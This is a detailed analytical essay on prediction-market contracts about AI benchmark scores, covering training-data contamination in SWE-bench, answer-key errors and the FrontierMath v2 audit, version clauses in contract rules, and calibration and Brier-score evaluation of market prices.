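Manifold's *Will o3 perform as well on the FrontierMath holdout dataset* was a direct bet on a check of this kind. It would pay YES if o3 scored within 5 points of its announced 25% on the 50 held-out problems that Epoch AI was then preparing. The price was 72% in February 2025 and 59% in March. Traders with no suspicions of OpenAI should have paid roughly these prices, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would solve between 10 and 15 of 50 problems only about 67% of the time. The contract's rules also mistakenly required a NO settlement if testing wasn't complete by 31 December 2024, which had already passed. Traders assumed the creator meant 2025.

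### Memorized fixes in SWE-bench

SWE-bench has no comparable held-out set, and companies can train on its public bug reports and fixes. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended that other developers stop too. The reasons were contamination and faulty tests.

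OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. A separate model judged how much each one recalled, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models questioned could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number.

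OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter that its description didn't mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter in a later release. This is good evidence that contamination can turn a failure into a success, but OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized or what the scores would have been without memorization.

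Two academic studies from autumn 2026 estimate the extent of contamination. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a task's ID and parts of the bug report, but no code. Human experts then looked for correct details that the models hadn't been given. Every model recalled such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the fix or of the hidden tests on more than 18%.

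The researchers then disguised the projects without changing what the code did. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. They still used the original tests to check whether a fix worked.

| Model | Original SWE-bench Verified | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
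| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The drop for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite isn't comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues tested that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, renaming lowered scores more than any other single change.

Disguising a project might make the tasks harder even for a model that hasn't memorized the fixes. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. That supports their case, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified the model lost about a quarter of its successes, and a similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could have masked. The study also can't fully separate memorized fixes from general familiarity with a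 project, which isn't cheating. An engineer who knows Django, one of the projects in SWE-bench, would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, looked for individual tasks that a model had probably seen. They tested whether a project was in a model's training data by asking the model to complete distinctive snippets of the project's code. If the project was there, they checked whether its code still contained the human fix at the model's training cutoff. For most of the top ten systems on the leaderboard in October 2025, only 174 of the 500 tasks were probably unseen. Without the suspect tasks, the ten systems' scores fell by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original values. The top system went from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the tenth from 70.4% to 62.1%.

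Part of that drop occurs because the remaining tasks are harder. About 15% of them would take an engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the full set. If each system had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, the top one would have scored 76.3% on the remaining tasks and the tenth 67.3%. Contamination could therefore explain only about 1.6 points of the top system's drop and 5.3 points of the tenth's. Wu and colleagues also found that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for the best 2025 one. Contamination probably adds a few points to leading systems' scores, which is too little to explain most of their progress but enough to decide a contract whose threshold is close to the top score.

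Some developers now correct for memorization. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization before releasing Claude Opus 4.7 and left the flagged ones out of its headline scores. This is more honest, but it gives people writing contracts one more version of the score to choose from.

A model can also find a fix during the test if its working copy of the project includes later changes. Epoch AI prevents this by deleting any project history later than the bug report and cutting off network access. The bug report or its comments can also contain the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work by Aleithan and colleagues, who found this in 32.67% of successful fixes. An "obvious cheating" rule wouldn't void those scores, since the model only read what the tester had given it.

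### Finding answers to Humanity's Last Exam online

Outside researchers can obtain the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so the questions and discussions of their answers can end up on the web. This mainly affects scores from models that search the web during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines the problem using medical questions from the exam and five other medical tests, comparing accuracy before and after correcting for contamination. Most of the experiments use Tongyi Deep Research, partly because the researchers could read its every search, page visit and reasoning step. When a company reports a score from a closed system, outsiders usually can't check whether the model opened a page with the answers.

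Cutting off a model's internet access during the test stops it from finding the answers online, but also removes the search ability that a score earned with search tools is meant to include. A developer who wants to keep search can block pages known to contain the questions, or read the transcripts afterward and discard answers that the model copied. Both methods can miss copies of the questions that nobody has noticed.

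### Contamination clauses at settlement

AI Digest's rules for FrontierMath had the most explicit contamination clause. A score would be "adjusted or disqualified" if there was evidence that contamination had substantially raised it. The Manifold contracts left the matter to the creator's discretion or to expert opinion.

No contract on FrontierMath, SWE-bench or Humanity's Last Exam is known to have settled differently because of a clause on contamination or advance access. AI Digest's final 2025 figures for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified matched published scores without adjustment.

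One reason is that contracts on 2025 scores settled around the start of 2026, before OpenAI announced its findings on SWE-bench Verified and more than eight months before the two academic studies came out. Anyone who wanted to invoke a clause in January would have needed access to secret training data or a study that nobody had yet done.

AI Digest's clause applied only if seeing the answers had substantially raised a model's score, so showing that the model had seen them was not enough. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that all of the top ten systems failed even though the fixes had probably been in their training data. In 16 of them, the models looked for the bug in the wrong place. To apply the clause, a judge would have to estimate what the model would have scored without the contamination.

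Estimates of how much of a test is contaminated differ by detection method. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied several methods to MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. A web search flagged 13.8% of the questions as contaminated, while a test of whether models had memorized them flagged 72.5%. A judge who adjusted a score for contamination would get very different results depending on the method.

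Disqualifying the top score might not help either, because the next-best model has probably trained on much of the same public code. OpenAI found signs of contamination in models from all three companies it examined.

A contract could avoid these judgments by settling only on held-out problems, but there are so few of them that chance would strongly affect the score. Tier 4 has 20 held-out problems, so each is worth 5 points, and the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 11 points. That is much larger than the possible bias of a few points that the contract would avoid.

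## When a benchmark is corrected or replaced

Wrong answers in a benchmark's key limit how high a model can score. If 10% of the answers are wrong and a model never gives the same wrong answers, it can't score above 90%. To reach 85%, it must solve 85 of every 90 problems with correct answers in the key, or 94.4%. More generally, if a fraction *e* of the answers are wrong, reaching a threshold *t* requires a success rate of *t*/(1 − *e*) on those problems.

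| Wrong keys | Highest possible score | Needed on sound problems for 80% | For 85% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 81.6% | 86.7% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 95% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| 7% | 93% | 86.0% | 91.4% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 100% |

All four rates in the table are estimates for FrontierMath. Epoch AI had reviewers recheck a random sample of problems and found errors in about 1 in 20, which it compared to the error rate of ImageNet, an image-recognition dataset. In October 2025 it gave its launch estimate as 7%, knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and used 10% as a conservative figure.

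Early evidence hinted that the true error rate might be higher. According to the wiki article *FrontierMath* on systems-analysis.ru, the benchmark's original paper described a second review of 35 problems, which found two wrong answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. Two in 35 is about 6%, so the estimate of 1 in 20 may have counted only the wrong answers. A missing assumption can also make the keyed answer wrong, and if all six did, the error rate in this sample was 23%.

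Traders mostly assumed that 5% or 10% of FrontierMath problems contained errors. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which drew 293 forecasters and settled NO, listed a probable error rate of 10% among the reasons for a lower forecast. Bayesian, who created Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, used the same figure there and concluded that a score above 90% was almost impossible and 85% pretty hard. Bayesian planned a separate market on solving 85% of the solvable problems. Another trader on the Manifold market asked where the 10% came from and knew of no audit. A third preferred 5%, which meant a model would have to solve about 90% of the sound problems to score 85%.

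### The audit of FrontierMath

Before the large repair, Epoch AI dealt with two faulty Tier 4 problems in January 2026, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the models' old answers. The other had an error in the problem statement, and Epoch AI reran it on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right, and together they were worth about 4 percentage points.

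Epoch AI also corrected the wording of a public problem that month. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as written but not for the one its author had intended. Errors like this cause models to lose points for correct answers.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. The table combines the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* with the size of the original test.

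| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Neither corrected nor removed | 172 | 31 | 203 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), including 43% of those in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of those in Tier 4. The overall share was higher than the share flagged in May, even though Epoch AI had expected some of those flags to be false alarms.

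Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced version 2, called the errors "small but critical". This is compatible with the word "fatal" in the May notice, since even a small error, such as a missing condition or a slip in a formula, can change the answer. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consulting firm's blog post, describes the 42% as comparable to ImageNet's error rate, but Epoch AI had made that comparison about its early estimate of 1 in 20.

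### The same models on both versions

Epoch AI reported that models scored higher on the corrected version than on the original but ranked similarly on both. The new leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Because Fable 5 was new, its scores don't show how much of the rise came from the correction, which requires comparing the same model's scores on both versions.

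| Model | Problems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | Tier 4 | 48% | 75.6% |

The 52.4% comes from Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* (2026), which listed it in mid-May as the top score on Epoch AI's leaderboard. The other figures come from Digital Applied, which took the version 2 scores from the aggregator LM Council.

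These figures are secondhand, but the two for GPT-5.5 Pro look like real Epoch AI results because they correspond to whole numbers of private problems, 152 of 290 on version 1 and 250 of 285 on version 2. LM Council's scores for Claude Fable 5 also match the ones Epoch AI published.

The Tier 4 gains are harder to interpret. On version 1, GPT-5.5 solved 17 of 48 private problems. Version 2 has 41 private Tier 4 problems, at most 12 of them corrected. If GPT-5.5 had solved the same 17 problems and every corrected one, it would have scored 29 of 41, or 71%. The reported 72.5% is slightly higher, so the model probably also did better on some unchanged problems, through luck or different settings. Google's system, unlike the other models, had no computing limit on version 1, so its two scores are not strictly comparable.

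### Whether a model could have scored 85% on version 1

GPT-5.5 Pro's results offer a test of how much the errors limited scores on version 1. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, 172 (57.3%) needed no correction. If GPT-5.5 Pro had solved 87.7% of these, its rate on version 2, and received no credit on the rest, it would have scored 50.3% on version 1.

Its actual score was about 2 points higher. To gain those points, the model would have had to match the answer key on about 5% of the faulty problems. Scores vary by nearly 2 points between runs, so the true share could easily be zero or 10%.

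Even a model that solved every sound problem was very unlikely to reach 80% or 85% on version 1. The sound problems alone would have given it 57.3%. To reach 80%, it would also have had to give the keyed answer on 53% of the faulty problems, and to reach 85%, on 65% of them. GPT-5.5 Pro did so on only 5%, a rate that would have brought the total to just under 60%.

It wasn't strictly impossible, because a model can sometimes give the keyed answer to a faulty problem. If the problem leaves out an assumption that specialists usually make, a model may make it too and reach the answer the author intended. A model could also repeat the author's mistake. A stronger model might be better than GPT-5.5 Pro at guessing what an author meant, but it would need to guess correctly on most of the faulty problems.

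A model can also match a wrong answer key by memorizing it. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the private problems, and a model trained on them would probably have reproduced many of the wrong answers. GPT-5.5 Pro seems to have matched very few of them. This is decent evidence that the model hadn't memorized the answers, and the evidence doesn't depend on the held-out problems being as hard as the others.

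The audit also changes how to interpret Epoch AI's finding in October 2025 that models had together solved 57% of the private problems at least once. Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and it solved none. Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time would level off below 70% even with repeated attempts. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that the models probably couldn't solve about 20% of the problems.

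Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025, almost the same as the share that turned out to be sound. The match may be partly a coincidence, since some of the solved problems could have been faulty. But if most of them were sound, models had already solved nearly every sound problem, and faulty problems accounted for much of what remained unsolved.

Some traders had treated the estimate as a limit on AI itself. In the comments on Manifold's 85% contract, automated accounts said they bet NO because current architectures hit a "fundamental wall" at around 70%. Version 1 did have a ceiling, but they were wrong about its cause and height. Before the audit, Epoch AI had projected a score of 70% in the first half of 2026. The leading score on version 1 was 52.4% in mid-May, but Claude Fable 5 easily passed 70% on version 2 before the end of June.

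All contracts on 2025 scores had reached their deadlines before the audit. If that year's best score, 40.7%, rose in the same proportion as GPT-5.5 Pro's, it would be roughly 70% on version 2. At that score, the contracts with thresholds of 80% and 85% would probably still have settled NO, but one with a threshold of 50% or 60% would probably have settled YES.

### What the version clauses do

The correction raised the question of which version counted for contracts still open in June 2026. The table applies the wording of four contracts to the same hypothetical bet, that GPT-5.5 Pro will score at least 85% on Tiers 1–3.

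| Wording | Where it appears | Score that counts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only the original FrontierMath benchmark" | Manifold's 80% and 85% contracts for 2026 | 52.4% if corrections don't count, 87.7% if they do | NO or YES |
| "An updated version … with comparable difficulty" | Manifold's Tier 4 contract for 2026 | 87.7%, if the judge finds the difficulty comparable | Probably YES |
| Epoch AI's leaderboard for Tiers 1–3 | Polymarket's contracts for June 2026 | The score on the page, so 87.7% once listed | YES |
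| No version clause | Manifold's 85% contract with a deadline at the start of 2028 | Any credible score on FrontierMath | Probably YES |

The wording about the original benchmark is the hardest to apply. It began when a trader, Eric Neyman, asked in a comment under the 85% contract what would happen if Epoch AI added Tier 4. Neyman thought it fairest to use the original test, allowing for small tweaks and corrections. Bayesian replied that only the original benchmark counted, without mentioning corrections, and Manifold added a summary of that reply to the contract on 21 December 2024. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* has the same sentence in its rules.

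A literal reading of "original" would exclude far more than the corrections. Both contracts quote a paper that analyzed 119 problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, the collection had grown to 197 by early December 2024 and reached 300 only in February 2025. Yet in February 2026 Bayesian defined the benchmark in the 80% contract as Tiers 1–3, which by then meant all 300 problems. If problems written after the clause can count, excluding corrections to the first problems would be odd.

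The clause is therefore better read as counting version 2 of Tiers 1–3. It was meant to stop Epoch AI's harder problems from changing the bet, and a corrected problem is closer to what the problem's author intended. On this reading, Claude Fable 5's score of 87% was enough to settle both contracts YES in June 2026. In April, traders had priced the 80% contract at 45% and the 85% contract at 35%.

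The case for NO is that Epoch AI changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems, which is hard to call a small tweak. Some traders had also bought NO because wrong answer keys made high scores hard to reach. Their reasoning holds only if the errors stay in the test, so they were betting on the version clause as well as on the models. Under a strict reading, the contracts would still depend on a test that Epoch AI now labels old and on which a score of 85% is almost unreachable.

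The rules of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* allow for an updated version of the benchmark, on the sole condition that it be of comparable difficulty. This bucket market copies a question from AI Digest's 2026 survey, and Eli Lifland makes the final ruling. A mathematician would probably find the old and new versions of Tier 4 about equally hard, since 31 of the 43 remaining problems are unchanged and the rest are corrected versions of old ones. Someone could argue that the test became easier because models' scores rose so much, but wrong answer keys had held the earlier scores down.

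The choice of version makes a large difference in that market. Claude Fable 5's Tier 4 score on version 2 falls in the 80–90% bucket, while the 48% that Google's system scored on version 1 falls in the 40–50% bucket. Fable 5's score corresponds to 36 of the 41 private problems, so one more correct answer would have moved it into the top bucket, which starts at 90%.

Polymarket's rules linked to Epoch AI's leaderboard but didn't specify a version. The contracts on OpenAI's GPT models had a deadline of 30 June 2026. On 17 May, the contract on a 60% score was trading at 58% and the one on a 70% score at 24%. Epoch AI had posted its notice about the errors six days earlier, and Polymarket warned on its page that corrections could shift the scores.

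A trader could have estimated the size of the shift. If a third of the problems were faulty and GPT-5.5 Pro had earned no credit on them, its 52.4% score meant it had solved about 79% of the rest. That would clear both thresholds without a new model. The main risk for a YES buyer was that Epoch AI might not finish its review by the end of June.

Epoch AI released version 2 18 days before the deadline, but without scores for the GPT Pro models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, reports that those scores would follow shortly. By 14 June, Digital Applied was quoting GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 87.7%. Once that score was on Epoch AI's leaderboard, the rules favored YES on both contracts.

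Little money depended on this. By 17 May the two contracts had a combined trading volume of $35,531, according to Polymarket.

Bayesian copied the 85% bet from Manifold's contract *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*, which has no clause specifying which version of the benchmark counts. Any credible report of a score above 85.0% on "the FrontierMath benchmark" counts, and since June 2026 people have used that name for version 2. The contract's creator can still reject a result as invalid, but would have to explain why the corrected version was the wrong test to use.

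*Every Benchmark is Broken*, a post on LessWrong, recommends audits by AI and finer version control for benchmarks. FrontierMath already had version numbers, and the January repairs produced version 1.1.4. A contract could specify a version, but that would also lock in any undiscovered errors. A clause that accepts corrections to existing problems and excludes new ones would have avoided the dispute over the word "original".

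### Errors in SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam

SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests instead of answer keys, and a faulty test can reject a fix that works. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors. If no model could pass a faulty task, the highest possible score would be 90–95%, and a model would need to solve between 89.5% and 94.4% of the sound tasks to reach 85%. To reach 95%, it would need to solve every sound task, even if only 5% of the tasks were faulty.

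This ceiling is less firm than FrontierMath's because a model that has memorized the public fix can pass even a faulty test. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about the same as the estimated error rate. Models can therefore score high on SWE-bench Verified despite the faulty tests, but the last few points may reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI also withdrew from the benchmark, which removed a source of scores for contracts that accept lab-reported results.

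As on FrontierMath, wrong answer keys can limit the score a model gets by answering correctly on Humanity's Last Exam. If a tenth of its 2,500 keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 90%. Manifold's "above 90%" contract could then resolve YES only if a model matched some of the wrong keys, which a model with web search might do by finding a posted copy of the answers.

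## How to tell whether a price was too high or too low

A contract correctly priced at 43% settles NO 57% of the time, so a single NO is only slight evidence that the price was too high. Suppose one person thinks the true probability was 20% and another accepts the market's 43%. The first gave NO an 80% chance and the second gave it 57%, so a NO should shift the odds toward the first person's view by a factor of only 1.4. Decision Science News made a similar point about Brexit. Events that a market puts at 10% should happen 10% of the time, and the market would have a problem if they never did.

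### Calibration and the Brier score

Prices are calibrated if events happen about as often as their prices imply, so that events priced at 20% happen about 20% of the time. Page and Clemen (2013) tested this in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* using 1,787 markets that ran for about a month or longer on Intrade, an early prediction market site. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. Long shots were therefore too expensive and favorites too cheap, a pattern economists call the favorite–longshot bias.

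Detecting a pricing error takes many outcomes. If a market priced a series of unrelated contracts at 43% when the true probability was 30%, about 58 would have to settle before the expected shortfall in successes was twice its standard error. Even then, a test that required a shortfall that large would miss the error about half the time.

The Brier score, a broader measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the price and the outcome, which counts as 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Lower scores are better. A price of 43% scores 0.185 if the contract resolves NO and 0.325 if it resolves YES, while a price of 50% always scores 0.25.

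Calibration alone does not guarantee a good score. If 30% of a set of events happen, someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.21. To do better, a forecaster has to tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) therefore compares every Brier score with that of a constant forecast at the base rate, the share of questions that settle YES. On the paper's sample of recent Polymarket questions, the constant forecast scored 0.216. On a set where only 5% of contracts settle YES, it would score below 0.05 without using any information about individual questions.

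### Four contracts on one score

Polymarket's ladder on Gemini 3 and FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 shows how these measures can mislead. Its four contracts had a deadline of 31 January 2026, and all settled NO. The table gives their prices 15 days before the deadline.

| Threshold | Correct answers needed, of 290 | Price on 16 January 2026 | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 116 | 43% | 0.185 |
| 50% | 145 | 17.5% | 0.031 |
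| 60% | 174 | 4.3% | 0.002 |
| 70% | 203 | 2.6% | 0.001 |

The mean Brier score of about 0.055 looks excellent mostly because the two highest thresholds were easy to call. If Polymarket had added contracts at 80% and 90% and traders had priced both at 1%, the mean would have dropped to 0.036 without anyone forecasting better. With only the 40% contract, it would have been 0.185. If all four prices had matched the true probabilities, the expected score would have been 0.114, so the market's score also benefited from luck.

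The prices implied that all four contracts would most likely fail, as they did. The lack of successes is therefore not strong evidence that the prices were too high, even though they add up to 0.67 expected successes. A model that misses 40% also misses 50%, 60% and 70%, so the chance that all four contracts fail is the chance that the 40% contract fails, which is 57%. Multiplying the four chances of failure gives only 44% because it treats the contracts as independent.

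Assuming the contracts are independent causes a far larger error when estimating the chance that all four pay out. At these prices, independent contracts would all pay out about 1 time in 12,000. The actual ladder implied a 2.6% chance, or about 1 in 38, because a score of 70% would have paid out all four.

Contracts outside a ladder can also depend on the same score. Polymarket had a combined bet, recorded by Struct, that required Gemini 3 to score at least 40% on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and a Google model to lead a chatbot ranking on 31 January. Gemini 3 fell short on FrontierMath, which was enough to make that bet fail too. Counting it as a fifth failed forecast would mostly count the same score again.

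The choice of what to count can reverse a result even for a whole exchange. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 588 million trades on Polymarket. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when related contracts were grouped and each group counted once. Groups with many contracts tended to have worse returns on long shots, and they had the most weight in the first average.

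### A miss or a bad price

A price was unreasonable only if it was wrong given what traders could have known at the time. The main evidence in January was Gemini 3 Pro's score of 38%, which Epoch AI had measured soon after the model's release. The model had answered about 110 problems correctly, six short of the 40% threshold. Connection errors had stopped it from completing ten problems, which Epoch AI marked as wrong after at least ten retries each. If the model had solved those at the same rate as the rest, it would have scored about 39%.

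Epoch AI had already rerun Gemini 2.5 Pro without the errors that affected its first test. If Gemini 3 Pro's scores varied between runs as much as GPT-5's did, a clean rerun would have had roughly a 40% chance of reaching 116 correct answers. Epoch might not have rerun Gemini 3 Pro by the deadline, but another Gemini 3 model could also have reached 116. A price of 43% was probably somewhat high, though a sensible trader could have paid it.

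The 17.5% price for a score of 50% is harder to defend. That score required 35 more correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro had given, far more than a rerun could add by luck, and no model from any company had scored above 40.7% in 2025. Google would have needed a much stronger Gemini 3 model, and Epoch AI would have had to test and list it within 15 days. Dividing the 50% contract's price by the 40% contract's shows that traders gave a Gemini model that reached 40% a 41% chance of also reaching 50%. That seems too high, since the easiest way to reach 40% was to solve just a few more problems.

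The prices at the two highest thresholds also look inconsistent. They implied a 1.7% chance of a score from 60% up to 70%, and a 2.6% chance of 70% or more. It's hard to think of evidence that would have made the higher range more likely. This criticism would hold even if Gemini had scored 75%.

Later results don't belong in this assessment because traders in January couldn't have known them. For example, in mid-May the page for a later ladder, Polymarket's *Google Gemini score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* (2026), still listed Gemini's score on Tiers 1–3 as 37–38%.

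Some traders may also know more than the public. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th, and it released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Four of them together made over $13,000, according to Drew, in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. A price that looks too high could reflect a leak, so an outsider can judge only whether it was reasonable given public information.

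### Finding the market's middle estimate

*Prediction markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) explains that well-designed contracts can reveal a market's expected means and medians as well as probabilities. For a benchmark, the median is the score that traders thought the result was equally likely to land above or below.

The median in a bucket market is the score at which the prices, added from the lowest range upward, reach 50%. If the prices don't add up to 100%, they should first be scaled so that they do. The same method applies to the ranges implied by Manifold's 2025 ladder on Humanity's Last Exam. The ranges up to a score of 50% had a combined probability of 45%, and the 50–75% range had 37%. The median is therefore 5/37 of the way through the 50–75% range, or about 53%. This assumes that traders spread their probability evenly within the range, which matters more when the range is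 wide.

In a ladder, the median is the score at which the price would cross 50%. The lowest Gemini contract cost less than 50%, so the median was below a score of 40%. It couldn't have been much below 38%, because Gemini 3 Pro's score was already on the leaderboard. The final result also fell between 38% and 40%, so the traders' median was nearly exact, even though they probably paid too much for the contract on a score of 50%.

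### When the displayed price isn't a good estimate

The price shown on a market's website may not be one at which anyone can trade. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If the gap is more than 10 cents, it displays the price of the last trade, which could be old.

Polymarket's later Gemini ladder, which ran until 30 June 2026, had very wide gaps between buying and selling prices. On 27 April, Orrery's *Will Google Gemini score at least 40% on the FrontierMath Benchmark?* (2026) listed the 40% contract at 73 cents, with a gap of 43.7 cents and only $7.36 of trading in the previous day. If 73 cents was the midpoint, a buyer would have paid about 95 cents and a seller would have received about 51. Anyone who put the probability between about 51% and 95% had no reason to accept either offer, so the market was consistent with any belief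 in that range.

On 14 May, the same ladder priced a score of at least 50% at 42% and a score of at least 60% at 55%, although prices should fall as thresholds rise. Betting for the 50% contract and against the 60% contract would have cost 87 cents at those prices and paid at least $1, but the gaps between buy and sell offers could easily have exceeded the profit. By the next day, according to Polymarket, the 50% contract had risen to 62% after only $91 of additional trading. A stored copy of Accrue's *Will Google Gemini score at least 50% on the FrontierMath Benchmark?* from early June shows it at 25%. A report that quoted only one of these three prices for the 50% contract could give a very different impression depending on which it chose.

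Struct counted 1,778 traders on the January ladder's 40% contract, compared with 188 on the equivalent June contract in Struct's *Will Google Gemini score at least 40% on the FrontierMath Benchmark?*. Even with more traders, the Brier score depended on the date of the price. Accrue's *Will Google Gemini 3 score at least 60% on the FrontierMath Benchmark* lists the average prices that some of the January ladder's traders paid for YES on the 60% contract, which range from 0.6 to 38.3 cents. At 38.3 cents, that contract's Brier score would be 0.147, about 80 times its score on 16 January.

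Trading volume is also a poor guide to how much information a price contains. The least likely contract in the January ladder, on a score of 70%, had the most volume, at $701,000, according to Struct. On the 40% contract, one trader added a lot of volume but almost no new information by buying 10,000 NO shares at 99.9 cents, spending $9,990 for a chance to make $10.

### Long shots and money tied up

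Correcting an overpriced long shot takes a lot of money for a small return. One trader paid about $100 for 9,055 YES shares on the 70% contract, at 1.1 cents each. Taking the other side would have required about $8,955 to win about $100. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents in Polymarket's technology category lost 20.7% on average when each contract counted equally. When they weighted purchases by dollars spent, the estimated loss was similar but too uncertain to rule out a gain.

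Waiting for settlement makes the problem worse. In Page and Clemen's model, traders value a later payout less than money now. Suppose they want an expected payout of $1.10 for every dollar they tie up. At a price of 20%, a trader will buy YES only if they think the probability is above 22%, and will buy NO only if they think it's below 12%. Someone who believes the probability is 15% won't bet against the price, even though they think it's too high. At a price of 80%, buyers of YES are the ones who hold back. The model therefore predicts that prices long before settlement are too close to 50%, and in the Intrade data this bias grew with the time remaining.

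Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a similar pattern on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, prices were close to calibrated on average in the final hour, but more than a month before settlement they were too close to 50%. At the average size of that early effect, a price of 20% corresponds to a probability of about 14%, assuming no general tilt toward YES or NO. The effect varied greatly by subject, and Le did not estimate it separately for AI. It is therefore a reason to suspect that a contract on an unlikely score is overpriced when settlement is far off, but it can't reliably show by how much.

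Play money is probably less of a problem than it seems. Christiansen (2007) ran small prediction markets and found them very well calibrated even without an incentive to trade, as long as enough people took part. Manipulation sometimes worked, but only in very small markets. The main reason to doubt the price of a Manifold contract with a dozen traders is therefore the small number of traders, rather than the play money. Mana tied up for a year also can't go into other bets, so the waiting problem applies to play money as well.

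### Which contracts get counted

People tend to create contracts on scores just above the current record. The June ladder's thresholds were 40%, 45%, 50% and 60%, when Google's best score was about 38%. There was no contract on 30% because Gemini had already passed it. If progress pauses for a few months, many such contracts resolve NO together. Only 38% of the settled Kalshi contracts in Le's data paid YES. Traders can allow for this in their prices, so a mostly NO record doesn't in itself show that prices were too high.

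Early settlement creates a subtler bias: a sample of open contracts can make traders look more optimistic than they were. Manifold's main contract on a FrontierMath score above 30% in 2025 paid out on 31 January of that year. Someone who collected the prices of open contracts in July would have missed it and found only contracts that no model had yet satisfied, so the sample would include too many that eventually failed.

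Old copies of web pages are not a random sample of past prices. A popular contract is more likely to have a surviving copy than an obscure one, and people may save a page because its price looks strange or has just moved. Someone who already knows the outcome can also choose, even unintentionally, the copy that makes the better story.

A fair tally must at least include every contract on the benchmark, whether or not it drew attention, and use prices from times fixed in advance, such as one week and one month after each contract opened. Counting forward from the opening keeps contracts that pay out early, whereas counting back from the deadline can drop them. Such a tally is feasible for Polymarket because researchers can reconstruct its trades from public records.

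The tally would also need to count each underlying score once. It could average the Brier scores within a ladder and give the whole ladder the weight of one contract, or use only the contract whose price was closest to 50% at the chosen time. Contracts on different platforms that depend on the same score belong in the same group. Page and Clemen grouped election markets in a similar way. They put all the markets on George W. Bush's 2004 reelection in one group and sampled the same number of trades from every group.

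This leaves few independent results. A benchmark with one ladder per quarter would produce four a year, so reaching the 58 outcomes in the earlier example would take more than 14 years. Combining benchmarks would speed this up, but not in proportion to their number, because a strong new model often raises the top score on several at once.

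## FrontierMath contracts: prices and outcomes

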